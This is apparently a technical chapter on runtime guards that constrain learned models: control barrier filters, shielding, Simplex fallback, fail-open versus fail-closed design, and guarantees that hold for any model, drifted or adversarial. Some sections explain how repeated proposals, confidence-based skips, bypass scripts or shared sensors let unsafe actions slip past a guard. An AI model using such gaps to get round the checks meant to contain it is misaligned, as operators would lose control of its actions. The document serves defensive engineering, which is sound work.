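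These rules also differ in how much a drifted model can reduce a sound model's allocation. Suppose the first model drifts and its proposal rises to 120 offers, though its customers haven't changed. Projection now gives the campaigns 80 and 20 offers, so the second loses half of its previous 40 even though its own model is sound. Proportional scaling gives 67 and 33. Both rules keep the total at 100, but neither identifies which proposal should be cut. A shop that wants to limit such losses should also give each campaign its own cap.

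Scaling can be a form of weighted projection. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that weight the parts of the distance differently. If the guard divides each squared difference by the corresponding proposed amount, the weighted projection in this example gives exactly the proportional split. Choosing between the two methods therefore means judging which departures from the proposal matter most, which can't be done by formula.

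Correcting a proposal to the nearest permitted action works poorly when the proposal is the wrong kind of action. If a prescribing system proposes too much of the wrong medicine, the nearest permitted action may be a smaller dose of the same medicine. Nearness is also a poor guide when the permitted actions lie on opposite sides of the proposal. A robot heading straight for a pillar can pass to the left or the right, and tiny changes in its proposed path could switch the correction from one side to the other.

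A corrected system can also appear to work normally from outside. The shop sends 100 offers a day whether its models propose 105 or 500. The guard should therefore record both the proposed action and the one it carried out. The distinction also matters for retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, advises training the part of the learner that evaluates actions on the executed action. If the shop records a 35% discount when the customer got 20%, the next model will misjudge the effect of a 35% discount.

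### Filters that look ahead

Projecting one action at a time isn't enough when an action that is fine now can leave no good options a moment later. For example, a car can be under the speed limit and still be going too fast to stop in time. Control barrier functions deal with this by limiting how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region.

The designer writes a function h of the system's state x that is zero or more when the state is safe. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed command k that satisfies a condition on ḣ, the rate at which h changes. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper on avoiding moving obstacles, gives the usual form:

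minimise ½‖u − k‖² over commands u, subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h).

The function α increases with h, so h may fall quickly while it is large but must level off as it approaches zero. For example, if a car must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle, h can be its distance in metres minus 5. If the filter sets the speed v directly, ḣ = −v. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5h, so the car may drive at up to 10 m/s when it is 25 metres away but only 2 m/s at 9 metres.

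Changing α changes how early the filter intervenes. Filters that work from a safe set alone typically act only at its edge, so their corrections are late and abrupt (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*).

The optimisation may have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where safety conditions conflict with the limits of the machinery. In the example above, a car that follows v = 0.5h has to brake at 5 m/s² when it is travelling at 10 m/s. If its brakes can provide only 4 m/s², no command satisfies the condition, and the designer needs a smaller α. A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*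 describes how filtering can create undesired resting points. A robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle might stop in front of it, because standing still is the closest safe command to driving forward.

Shielding suits systems that choose from a list of separate actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the environment that gives the probability P(s, a)(s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Software uses it to calculate the risk of each action in each state:

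risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states. The shield allows only actions whose risk is no higher than a threshold. A "pre-shield" removes the other actions before the learner chooses, while a "post-shield" checks the learner's choice and replaces it if its risk is too high. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action that the learner rates highest. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield permits only the least risky ones.

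With a 5% threshold, the overall chance of an accident can still exceed 5%. The calculation assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible after the present action, but the shield allows it to take another 5% risk at the next step. A system that took a 5% risk 15 times in a row would have a 54% chance of an accident (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The shield also relies on a model of the environment, which somebody has to build and which can go out of date. Saxena and colleagues preferred to monitor behaviour directly because models of an operating system are hard to develop and only approximate the real thing.

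### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole decision-maker instead of adjusting its output. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers safely on critical equipment. It has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller that is simpler, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In each control cycle:

1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
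2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If it couldn't, the monitor discards the command and puts the trusted controller in charge.
5. Once the trusted controller has brought the system back to a comfortable state, the monitor returns control to the untrusted one.

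The test in step 3 checks what the fallback can do, so nobody needs to understand the neural network to apply it. The monitor must switch before an actual breach, while the fallback can still prevent one. Suppose the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and the car is travelling at 20 m/s. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 60 metres away, the monitor has half a second to switch. After that, the fallback can't stop the car in time.

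Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. One uses a neural network to balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. They calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and rod, scaled so that the fallback can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor checks the index every 2 milliseconds and also treats a late command from the network as a failure. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which rebalanced the rod before the network resumed control.

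They tested the present state instead of the predicted one, although they say that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction. They did this because the timing was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They saw no failures in extensive experiments.

The second system is a small rover that drives along a corridor. Its monitor uses a laser distance sensor to define three zones around the rover. The outer zone caps its speed at 1.5 m/s and the middle one at 1 m/s. In the inner zone the rover stops, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. This design combines correction, stopping and a handover to a person. The zones prevented a collision when the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond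 sensor cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more and the zones repeatedly slowed it, but it finished the 20-metre course without a stop.

These demonstrations don't provide a failure rate. The rover's protection is also weaker at the sides than at the front. The researchers kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and they argued that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But the design treats the network as untrusted, and a guard shouldn't depend on the model it is guarding against. The simulated attack broke the speed assumption, although nothing went wrong in that run.

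How far ahead the monitor must look is hard to determine without testing the real system. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. They injected faults into the untrusted controller, such as reversed steering. In an idealised simulation, looking one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting failed in every configuration, by as much as 11 metres. A look-ahead of 10 steps still failed in two of the nine combinations of fallback and path. Only 15 steps worked in all nine, with deviations below 0.69 metres. The longer look-ahead compensated for effects such as wheel slip, which the monitor's equations left out. However, it also makes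 the monitor take over earlier, so the better controller drives less.

A monitor with a single threshold can switch control back and forth. The fallback moves the system just inside the limit, the monitor returns control, and the faulty controller pushes the system out again. The standard fix is hysteresis, using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. The pendulum's monitor switches to the fallback at an index of 1 and switches back only below 0.1. Another option is a minimum dwell time, during which the fallback stays active regardless of the system's state. Jäger and colleagues return control only deep inside the recoverable region, and an additional margin made no systematic difference for their robot.

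Blending the two controllers' commands would avoid sudden switches, but the commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average command is to drive straight toward the pillar.

A shop can use the same design over longer periods. It might stop using its churn model when the model's scores call for more than 1,300 offers a day, and send discounts only to customers who haven't visited for 60 days. It could restore the model once the scores have called for fewer than 1,100 offers a day for a week. To check this, the shop has to keep running the model in the background without acting on its scores. The cap still has to apply to the fallback, since an old rule can overspend too.

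### A fallback inside an operating system

Saxena and colleagues apply this approach to LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a flash drive will answer a request quickly or slowly. LinnOS bases its prediction on the speed of recent requests and the number still waiting. If it predicts a slow answer, the system withdraws the request and sends it to a copy of the data on another drive. The danger is a "false submit", a request that the model predicts will be fast but turns out to be slow.

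The model learns from the workload's response times at the time of training. Saxena and colleagues note in their slides that the dividing line between fast and slow can move when the workload changes, while the model keeps using the old one. Their guardrail checks once a second whether false submits exceed 5%. If they do, it turns the model off and the system returns to its default behaviour.

The only measurement is a graph of average response times. After the guardrail trips, the average falls below that of LinnOS without one. The paper gives no figures for repeated trials or false trips, and the slides describe the experiments as preliminary. This kind of rule is practical here because the system learns within moments whether each prediction was right, while the shop has to wait a month to find out who left. A bound on the error rate also lets some errors through before the guardrail trips,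 which is acceptable for slow storage requests but not for collisions.

The published rule has no condition for turning the model back on. Saxena and colleagues describe disabling a model temporarily, so a complete version would need one.

They also list retraining the model and changing the workload as responses. Retraining addresses the cause of the breach, but it takes time, so the system needs protection in the meantime. A malicious program could also trigger retraining over and over. Changing the workload could mean slowing down or killing low-priority tasks to free memory, which they consider drastic and best reserved for cases where no fallback is feasible. Several guardrails on one machine may also interfere with each other, with the response to one breach causing another and the system oscillating between them.

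### Handing over and stopping

A person can judge circumstances that the rules don't cover, but only if the decision can wait. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes training setups in which a human overseer cancels dangerous actions and the system receives a penalty for each one, so it gradually learns to avoid them. Once the system is in use, the overseer's time limits how many decisions can be reviewed. Suppose a lender's guard normally refers 20 applications a day and each takes ten minutes to review, for a total of a little over three hours. If drift raises the number to 200, the lender needs 33 hours of review a day. The queue grows fastest when the model is performing worst, so the team has to decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody reaches. Leaving them on hold is usually safer than approving them automatically, though the delay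 hurts applicants.

Stopping everything makes sense when a breach suggests that the whole system is unsound and a safe resting state exists. A web shop has such a state because it can turn off its discounts within seconds, but a car in the fast lane can't safely cut its engine. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, discuss the spacecraft version, "safe mode", in which a satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and contacts the ground. This protects the satellite but stops its mission. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish such recovery guardrails, which only prevent a particular violation, from reversionary guardrails, which switch to a backup that can finish the job. A reversionary guardrail costs more because somebody has to build and maintain a second working system, so it is worth having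 when stops are expensive or frequent.

Hobbs and colleagues also compare switching with filtering. A filter can enforce many constraints at once and changes the command as little as possible, while a switch usually handles one or a few constraints and tends to intervene sooner than necessary. But a filter needs access to the low-level commands, so a team that buys a closed product and can only set its destination or turn it on and off will probably have to use a switch.

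### Telling the calling software

When a guard refuses an action, it must notify the software that requested it. Otherwise the shop's records may show a discount that no customer received. *ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way to report such outcomes with HTTP status codes, the numbers web services use to signal success or failure. Code 200 means that all checks passed, and the response includes the model's answer, its confidence and an explanation. Code 400 means that the input had the wrong form. Code 500 means that there was a problem such as data unlike the training data or a suspected attack. An error response names the check that failed and includes identifiers for the request and the error, so an engineer can trace the problem. A code 500 response also gives the threshold and the model's confidence.

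The test case is MoveReminder, an app that encourages people with type 2 diabetes to be more active. One model identifies the user's activity from a smartwatch's motion sensor, and a language model uses that activity to write a recommendation. When the sensor data is corrupted, the checks send the app an "out of distribution" error and it makes no recommendation. Without the checks, the first model still labels the data with an activity, and the language model then gives irrelevant advice. The checks are an inference guardrail because they examine the input, not the advice, but an application guardrail needs the same kind of message.

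Engineers seem to want such messages in principle. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues surveyed 30 practitioners, recruited through contacts and online forums, for *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025). The most common problem in production, with 19 mentions, was silent failure, where a model gives wrong answers without raising an error. Asked what should happen when a model deviates from normal behaviour, 21 chose retraining, 17 alerts, 16 more monitoring and 10 a replacement model. None of the reported answers was to limit what the system does in the meantime.

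Support for well-defined error codes was 80% in general but 50% for the codes in a worked example. Some respondents complained that one vague message covered several faults. They wanted codes in the 400s for the caller's mistakes and codes in the 500s for server faults. Respondents were also concerned that openly reporting a detected attack would help the attacker, so they suggested returning a generic error and logging the details internally.

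The 500 code is a questionable choice for a deliberate refusal because it normally signals a crash, and much software retries after a crash. A program that keeps resubmitting a forbidden offer adds load and fills the log with false activations. For the shop's cap, the guard should return the rule that applied, the limit and the time the count resets, and mark the refusal as final until then. If it corrected the action, it should return the amount it used. If the guard was unavailable, a retry is reasonable, so that case needs a different code.

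### When the guard itself fails

A guard can crash, lose its data or respond too late. The system around it then either blocks everything (failing closed) or lets everything through (failing open). If nobody chooses, the code will do one or the other by accident. For instance, Cedar ignores a rule that raises an error, so a "forbid" rule with an error fails open.

A check that failed closed caused an outage at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Google Cloud's Service Control system handles authorization, policies and quotas for every request from customers' software, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* (2025). Google had added a new quota check to it two weeks earlier. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy with unintended blank fields was then inserted and spread worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks,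 so the service kept crashing and restarting. Google Cloud (2025) said that the incident lasted three hours and that recovery involved bypassing the faulty quota check. The bypass made that one check fail open. The new code had a "red button" for turning it off but lacked proper error handling, according to the copy of the report posted by Ventrata (2025).

Making the whole service fail open would have been worse, because it would also have skipped the authorization checks. Each rule needs its own setting, because a short lapse in a quota that prevents overuse may do little damage, but a lapse in authorization could expose customers' data.

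For the shop's cap, the comparison is mostly about money. Suppose an hour without offers costs €200 in lost sales, while an hour of runaway offers without a cap costs €10,000. Failing open is cheaper only if the chance of runaway offers during the outage is below 2%. That chance is higher than on an ordinary day because guards and models often depend on the same data, so a single fault can break both (a common-cause failure). For example, a corrupted user table could crash the guard and inflate the churn scores at the same time.

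A moving machine such as a car needs a fallback that starts on its own when the monitor stops responding, because refusing all commands would leave the car without steering and accepting them all would let unsafe ones through. The pendulum's monitor reacts in a similar way when the network stops sending commands.

The shop could also take a middle course by lowering the central cap from 5,000 offers to 4,800 and letting each of its ten servers send up to 20 offers, keeping its own count, while the central guard is down. Even if every server used its full allowance, the total would stay within 5,000, as long as no server got a new allowance until the guard was back and had counted the old one.

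## Making the guarantee hold when the model behind it changes

When the online shop's supplier sends a new version of the churn model, nobody has to re-examine the cap of 5,000 offers a month, because the guard doesn't use the churn scores. Many guards aren't this independent of the model. If a guard misses some bad actions, more can get through when drift makes the model propose more of them, even if the guard hasn't changed.

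Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a guard's guarantee holds for every possible model, including one that drifts, is replaced by a new version mid-run, or is controlled by an attacker. Their condition applies to the whole set of actions the guard would accept and rules out the common practice of testing each proposal separately.

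### Why testing each proposal separately fails

Suppose a guard can't be certain whether an action is safe, because it relies on a noisy measurement or a simulation. Its designers tune the test so that it wrongly admits a bad proposal 5% of the time. If the model gets only one attempt, the risk is at most 5%. But planning software often tries something else after a refusal. Wan and colleagues consider a case where every available proposal is bad and the tests err independently. The chance that at least one of k bad proposals passes is

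1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 after 10 proposals and 0.92 after 50. This needs no malice, only persistence.

The result depends on how the errors of the tests are related:

| Bad proposals tried | Errors independent | Errors never coincide (worst case) | Errors always coincide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

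If the same faulty measurement determines the result of every test, retrying adds no risk. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the worst case.

Retries also make the guard's performance depend on the model. Suppose good proposals always pass, a share b of the model's proposals is bad, and the planner keeps trying until something passes. With independent errors, the share of executed actions that are bad is

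0.05b ÷ (0.05b + 1 − b).

When a guard has a 5% error rate and 10% of proposals are bad, about 0.6% of executed actions are bad. If drift raises the share of bad proposals to 90%, bad actions rise to 31% of those executed, even though the guard's error rate is unchanged.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in language models that write programs. They ran a more thorough set of automatic tests on programs that had passed a basic set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. When the researchers penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when they ignored the computing each attempt required. For some weak models it was zero. The same mechanism applies to physical actions.

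Running the same check several times and taking a majority vote can lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct and the check reliably accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass the check 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. With a single check, 56% of accepted answers are correct, but a majority vote over very many checks lowers this to 50%, because a wrong answer that passes each check 75% of the time almost always wins the vote.

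A team can limit the total risk by capping the number of attempts and making each test stricter. With ten attempts and an error rate of 0.5% each, the chance of at least one error is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. But stricter tests block more good actions. The calculation assumes that nobody chooses the proposals with knowledge of the guard's measurement errors.

### Certifying the whole set at once

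The guard can solve this by determining the full set of actions it would accept before it considers any proposal, and by controlling the risk that the set contains even one bad action. If every action in the set is safe, the model can use any method to choose among them, and retry any number of times, without selecting an unsafe action.

Let x be the true state of the system and V(x) the viable actions, those that keep the system within its bounds and leave the fallback able to take over. The guard doesn't know x precisely, so it computes a certified set Â from what it can observe. Wan and colleagues call the guard "setwise sound" at level α if

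P(Â contains an action outside V(x)) ≤ α.

The guarantee also requires that the model have no way around the guard. The system carries out a proposal only if it is in Â, the set of actions the guard allows, and otherwise switches to the fallback. The model has no other connection to the machinery, and the guard computes Â without relying on the model's claims about its current proposal.

The proof for a single decision has two halves:

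1. If the system carries out a bad proposal, that proposal must have been in Â, so Â contained a bad action. The chance of carrying out a bad proposal is therefore at most α, whatever the model does.
2. Now imagine the worst possible model, which knows the true state and the certified set and picks a bad action whenever Â contains one. It succeeds every time the guard's set is wrong. No guarantee that covers all models can therefore be better than the chance of a wrong set.

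Over a run of T decisions, a violation requires at least one wrong set or a failure of the design certificate. The certificate is the engineering argument, made in advance, that viable actions and the fallback keep the system within its bounds. If η is the chance that it fails, adding up the risks gives

P(any violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

With a risk of one in a million per decision, 10,000 decisions and η = 0.001, the chance of a violation is at most 10,000 × 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.011. This holds even if the errors are related, since the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. The model doesn't appear in the formula, so replacing it leaves the bound unchanged.

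But the sum grows with every decision. A car that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in 17 minutes. After 28 hours it has made a million, and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by separating the estimate of the state from the choice of actions. The guard keeps a set C of states that the system might be in, built so that the chance of C ever missing the true state during the run is at most Γ. It then certifies only actions that are viable in every state in C. If εₜ is the chance that this second calculation goes wrong at decision t, the bound becomes

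P(any violation) ≤ Γ + ε₁ + … + ε_T + η.

If a fixed calculation never admits an action outside the common set, every ε is zero and the bound on the chance of a violation reduces to Γ + η. With Γ = 0.005 and η = 0.001, that chance is at most 0.006 for the whole run. A longer run may need a larger C to keep Γ the same, and with a larger C the guard certifies fewer actions.

Suppose the state consists of 13 independent quantities and the guard builds C from a 95% interval for each. The chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 0.95¹³, or 51%. To reach 95% for all of them together without assuming independence, each interval has to extend 2.89 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96.

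The shop's cap is the easy case. If the log of sent offers is complete, C contains only one state, and the comparison with 5,000 involves no chance. The guard would therefore refuse an offer to a 5,001st customer every time the policy proposed one.

A worse model still makes the system do its job less well, because its proposals fall outside Â more often and the fallback runs more. Setwise soundness is also stricter than safety requires, since an uncertified action may turn out to be harmless. It is necessary, however, for guaranteeing that the system won't carry out uncertified actions, whatever model it uses.

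### Loopholes and changes the theorem doesn't cover

A rule that skips the check when the model's confidence is high breaks the guarantee, because a drifted model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. A model's suggestions can't break the guarantee if they can only shrink the certified set. For example, the shop could use the churn model to exclude customers without letting a high score override the cap. A forgotten script that writes directly to the email service would also bypass the guard, and no improvement to the guard would fix that.

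The theorem covers changes in the model, but drift also includes changes in the world. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, points out that the guarantee doesn't cover abrupt changes beyond the disturbances the designer assumed. If a floor becomes slippery, for example, the braking distance that V(x) relies on is wrong, and the guard may certify an action it should refuse. Reverting to an earlier version of the model doesn't correct that distance.

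Changing the guard or the fallback also requires a new safety argument that covers detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible. Wan and colleagues prove their result for a single guard and leave calculating V(x) to others. They report no experiments, so their theorem gives engineers conditions to meet but doesn't show how often real systems meet them.

### What the sensors can't distinguish

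No guard can be both safe and useful if its sensors can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose 80 km/h is fine on a dry road but dangerous on one with a thin layer of ice, and the two roads look nearly the same to the car's sensors. Three quantities matter:

- α is the chance that the guard's certified set contains a bad action on the icy road.
- β is the chance that the guard refuses 80 km/h on the dry road, where it is safe.
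- δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two roads. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any given set of readings has on the two roads. It is 0 if the readings follow the same pattern and 1 if they never overlap.

Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose δ is 0.10 and the guard must allow 80 km/h on the dry road with probability 0.95. Its decision depends only on the readings, so the probability of allowing 80 km/h can be at most 0.10 lower on the icy road. The guard therefore allows a dangerous speed there with probability at least 0.85. To reduce this risk to 0.001, it would have to refuse 80 km/h on the dry road at least 89.9% of the time.

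The limit applies to any decision rule, however sophisticated, because the proof uses only the readings. Taking more readings can help if the roads differ slightly in what the sensors measure, but not if the ice has no effect on the sensors. Adding a different kind of sensor, such as a road thermometer, could raise δ.

Designers can also avoid having to tell the situations apart. They might prohibit the system from driving when ice is possible, or permit only speeds that are safe with or without ice. If no proposal is safe in both situations, the guard must use the fallback. These options make the system slower or less available, but better sensing reduces these losses.

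### When the guard relies on the model it checks

The guarantee fails if the guard's estimate of the current state comes from the drifted model. The set C may then exclude the true state, and the guard will certify actions for the wrong situation even if its calculations are correct. For example, a speed guard may check the gap to the car ahead using the same perception model that failed to detect that car.

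Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe how sensor noise and data shifts pass through perception into the list of objects that later software reads. They recommend that perception software report its uncertainty, and report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail. These reports are a useful reason for more caution, but only if the software recognizes that something is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, lists other things that a guard and a planner may share, including internal representations, clocks and control authority. Any of these can lead to a common-cause failure.

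A US investigation into Tesla may provide an example from the road. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, detects the road ahead with cameras alone. When Tesla began to abandon radar in 2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes with the same problem, and in each of them the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

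This would be a common-cause failure, in which glare or dust defeats both the driving software and the system meant to detect the problem. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still investigating the alleged defect in July 2026, when it asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) which conditions the system cannot recognize.

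Using a second copy of the model as the guard doesn't solve the problem. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. If each fails on 5% of tasks, both fail on about 4.7%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A team that multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate the risk of both failing by a factor of 19.

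Replacing the second agent's model with a different one significantly weakened the link. Choosing that model from another company had no significant further effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a study of three different types of conventional classifier, whose joint error rate was 3.5 times what it would be if their errors were independent. Using a different algorithm therefore helps but doesn't guarantee independent errors, so a team needs to measure how often the guard and the model fail together.

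### TaxiNet: a guard made from the network's own values

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses camera images to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built guards for it from rules that link certain patterns of neuron values in its later layers to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another image, and after a set number of consecutive failures it aborts or enters a safe state.

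Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the check. The researchers sorted the network's estimates into a few broad categories of position and heading. Accuracy for position was 62.39% on all images and 65.78% on those that passed. For heading, it rose from 69.99% to 76%. In a probabilistic model of the whole system, the guard also reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

The network got the heading right in only 42% of the images the rules rejected, so the rules do identify worse images. But they caught only about a third of the heading errors. They helped little when the plane was furthest to the left, and therefore close to leaving the taxiway. The network placed the plane correctly in 25% of all such images and 30% of those that passed.

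This guard offers little protection against drift. The analysis assumes the distribution of images stays the same. New weather could produce errors without the patterns the rules detect, and a retrained network would need new rules because its neurons would respond differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that rules about neuron values are hard to interpret in terms of system safety. The traditional alternative is to infer the system's state from a separate source and check it against a rule that experts can read.

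Taking another image also brings back the problem of retries. In the probabilistic model, every new image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, but two images taken moments apart in the same fog are likely to share the same fault. If every image is misleading and the check wrongly passes 5% of them, three independent attempts let one through 14% of the time. TaxiNet's check is an inference guardrail and may be useful as an early warning. Limiting the plane's actual distance from the centre line would require a source of position other than TaxiNet.

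### Giving the guard its own information

The guard's information can be more or less independent of the model:

| Source | What it protects against | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities that need no model, such as money spent or speed | Any error in the model's predictions | Nobody can measure the harm directly, or the record is wrong |
| Separate sensors | Conditions that affect one type of sensor | A shared calibration or software fault affects them all |
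| A simpler detector | Errors peculiar to the learned model | The object is outside the detector's proven range, or a shared sensor fails |
| Wider margins around the model's output | Errors within the margin | Drift makes the errors larger than the margin allows |

The best quantities for a guard to check are those that can be measured without a model, provided they capture the harm. For example, a payment record shows how much the shop has given away, and a wheel sensor measures speed. The guard should read these directly, not through the model's data pipeline. But many harms, such as badly aimed discounts, can't be measured this way.

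Separate sensors help when one condition affects them differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of sunlight that blinds a camera while a radar continues to measure distance. The benefit can disappear if the fault lies in something the sensors share. A calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy, so a guard that has its own radar but uses the same calibration file as the system it checks can share that system's errors. A software fault can also freeze or delay the data before the system combines it.

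If the guard has to use the model's output, it can allow for error in that output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", a bound on how far the model's estimate can be from the truth, to work out which true states could have produced a given estimate. For example, if a lane detector is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres and puts the car 0.5 metres from the lane's edge, the true distance is between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. The guard has to choose actions that are safe across this whole range. The 0.3-metre bound comes from testing a particular detector under particular conditions, so it has to be tested again when the model or the conditions change.

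Wider margins can absorb a lot of error, but they make a guard more cautious. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) evaluated a method that keeps a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. The method assumes that perception errors are independent, but the researchers tested it with correlated errors. The set still contained the true state 84% to 98% of the time, while the single best guess was right as little as 3.8% of the time under heavy corruption. However, the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the size it would have needed if the method had accounted for the correlation. A guard that allows only actions that are safe in every one of those states will refuse much more often.

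The margin can also adapt while the system is running. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that compares its safety predictions with what happens and becomes more cautious after errors. In two simulated environments, it had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. But it offers only what Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee, which covers the long-run rate at which its uncertainty estimates are wrong. The filter may make several errors before it adapts, and it needs prompt feedback, which the shop lacks.

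A margin can also depend on the old model if the team calibrated it on the situations that model led the system into. A new model may lead the system into different ones. Wan and colleagues warn that such calibration does not by itself give a guarantee for every model, even if the perception software stays the same.

### Synergistic Simplex: borrowing only some of the model's outputs

A guard with its own simple detector can be so cautious that the system barely works. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to solve this for self-driving cars by letting the guard use some of the model's outputs. Their starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which pairs the learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector. The detector groups points from a lidar, a laser distance sensor, and its designers can prove that it detects any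 obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can still stop after detecting it.

Perception Simplex stops the car if the learned system misses a critical obstacle. But it has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked car that is not in the way. Synergistic Simplex takes lane boundaries from the learned system, so it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest.

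Bansal and colleagues decide which functions the guard may use by graphing which ones feed into which. The guard protects against faults in the learned obstacle detector. It may use lane detection because lane detection and the obstacle detector don't feed into each other. It may not use anything that feeds into the detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the guard. It also may not use functions that take the detector's output, since these would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover.

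They tested the design in a driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car drove as if it had not detected the obstacle. Each system had 10 runs in each situation:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
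| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, successful runs took about 15 seconds with either guard and 10.5 without one. Neither guarded car finished when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because the test ended once the car stopped.

The guard can also send the obstacle's location back to the planner, request a new plan and brake if that plan is still unsafe. In a separate simulator whose planner could accept this location as a constraint, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The retry adds no risk as long as the guard never approves an unsafe plan, which the design assumes.

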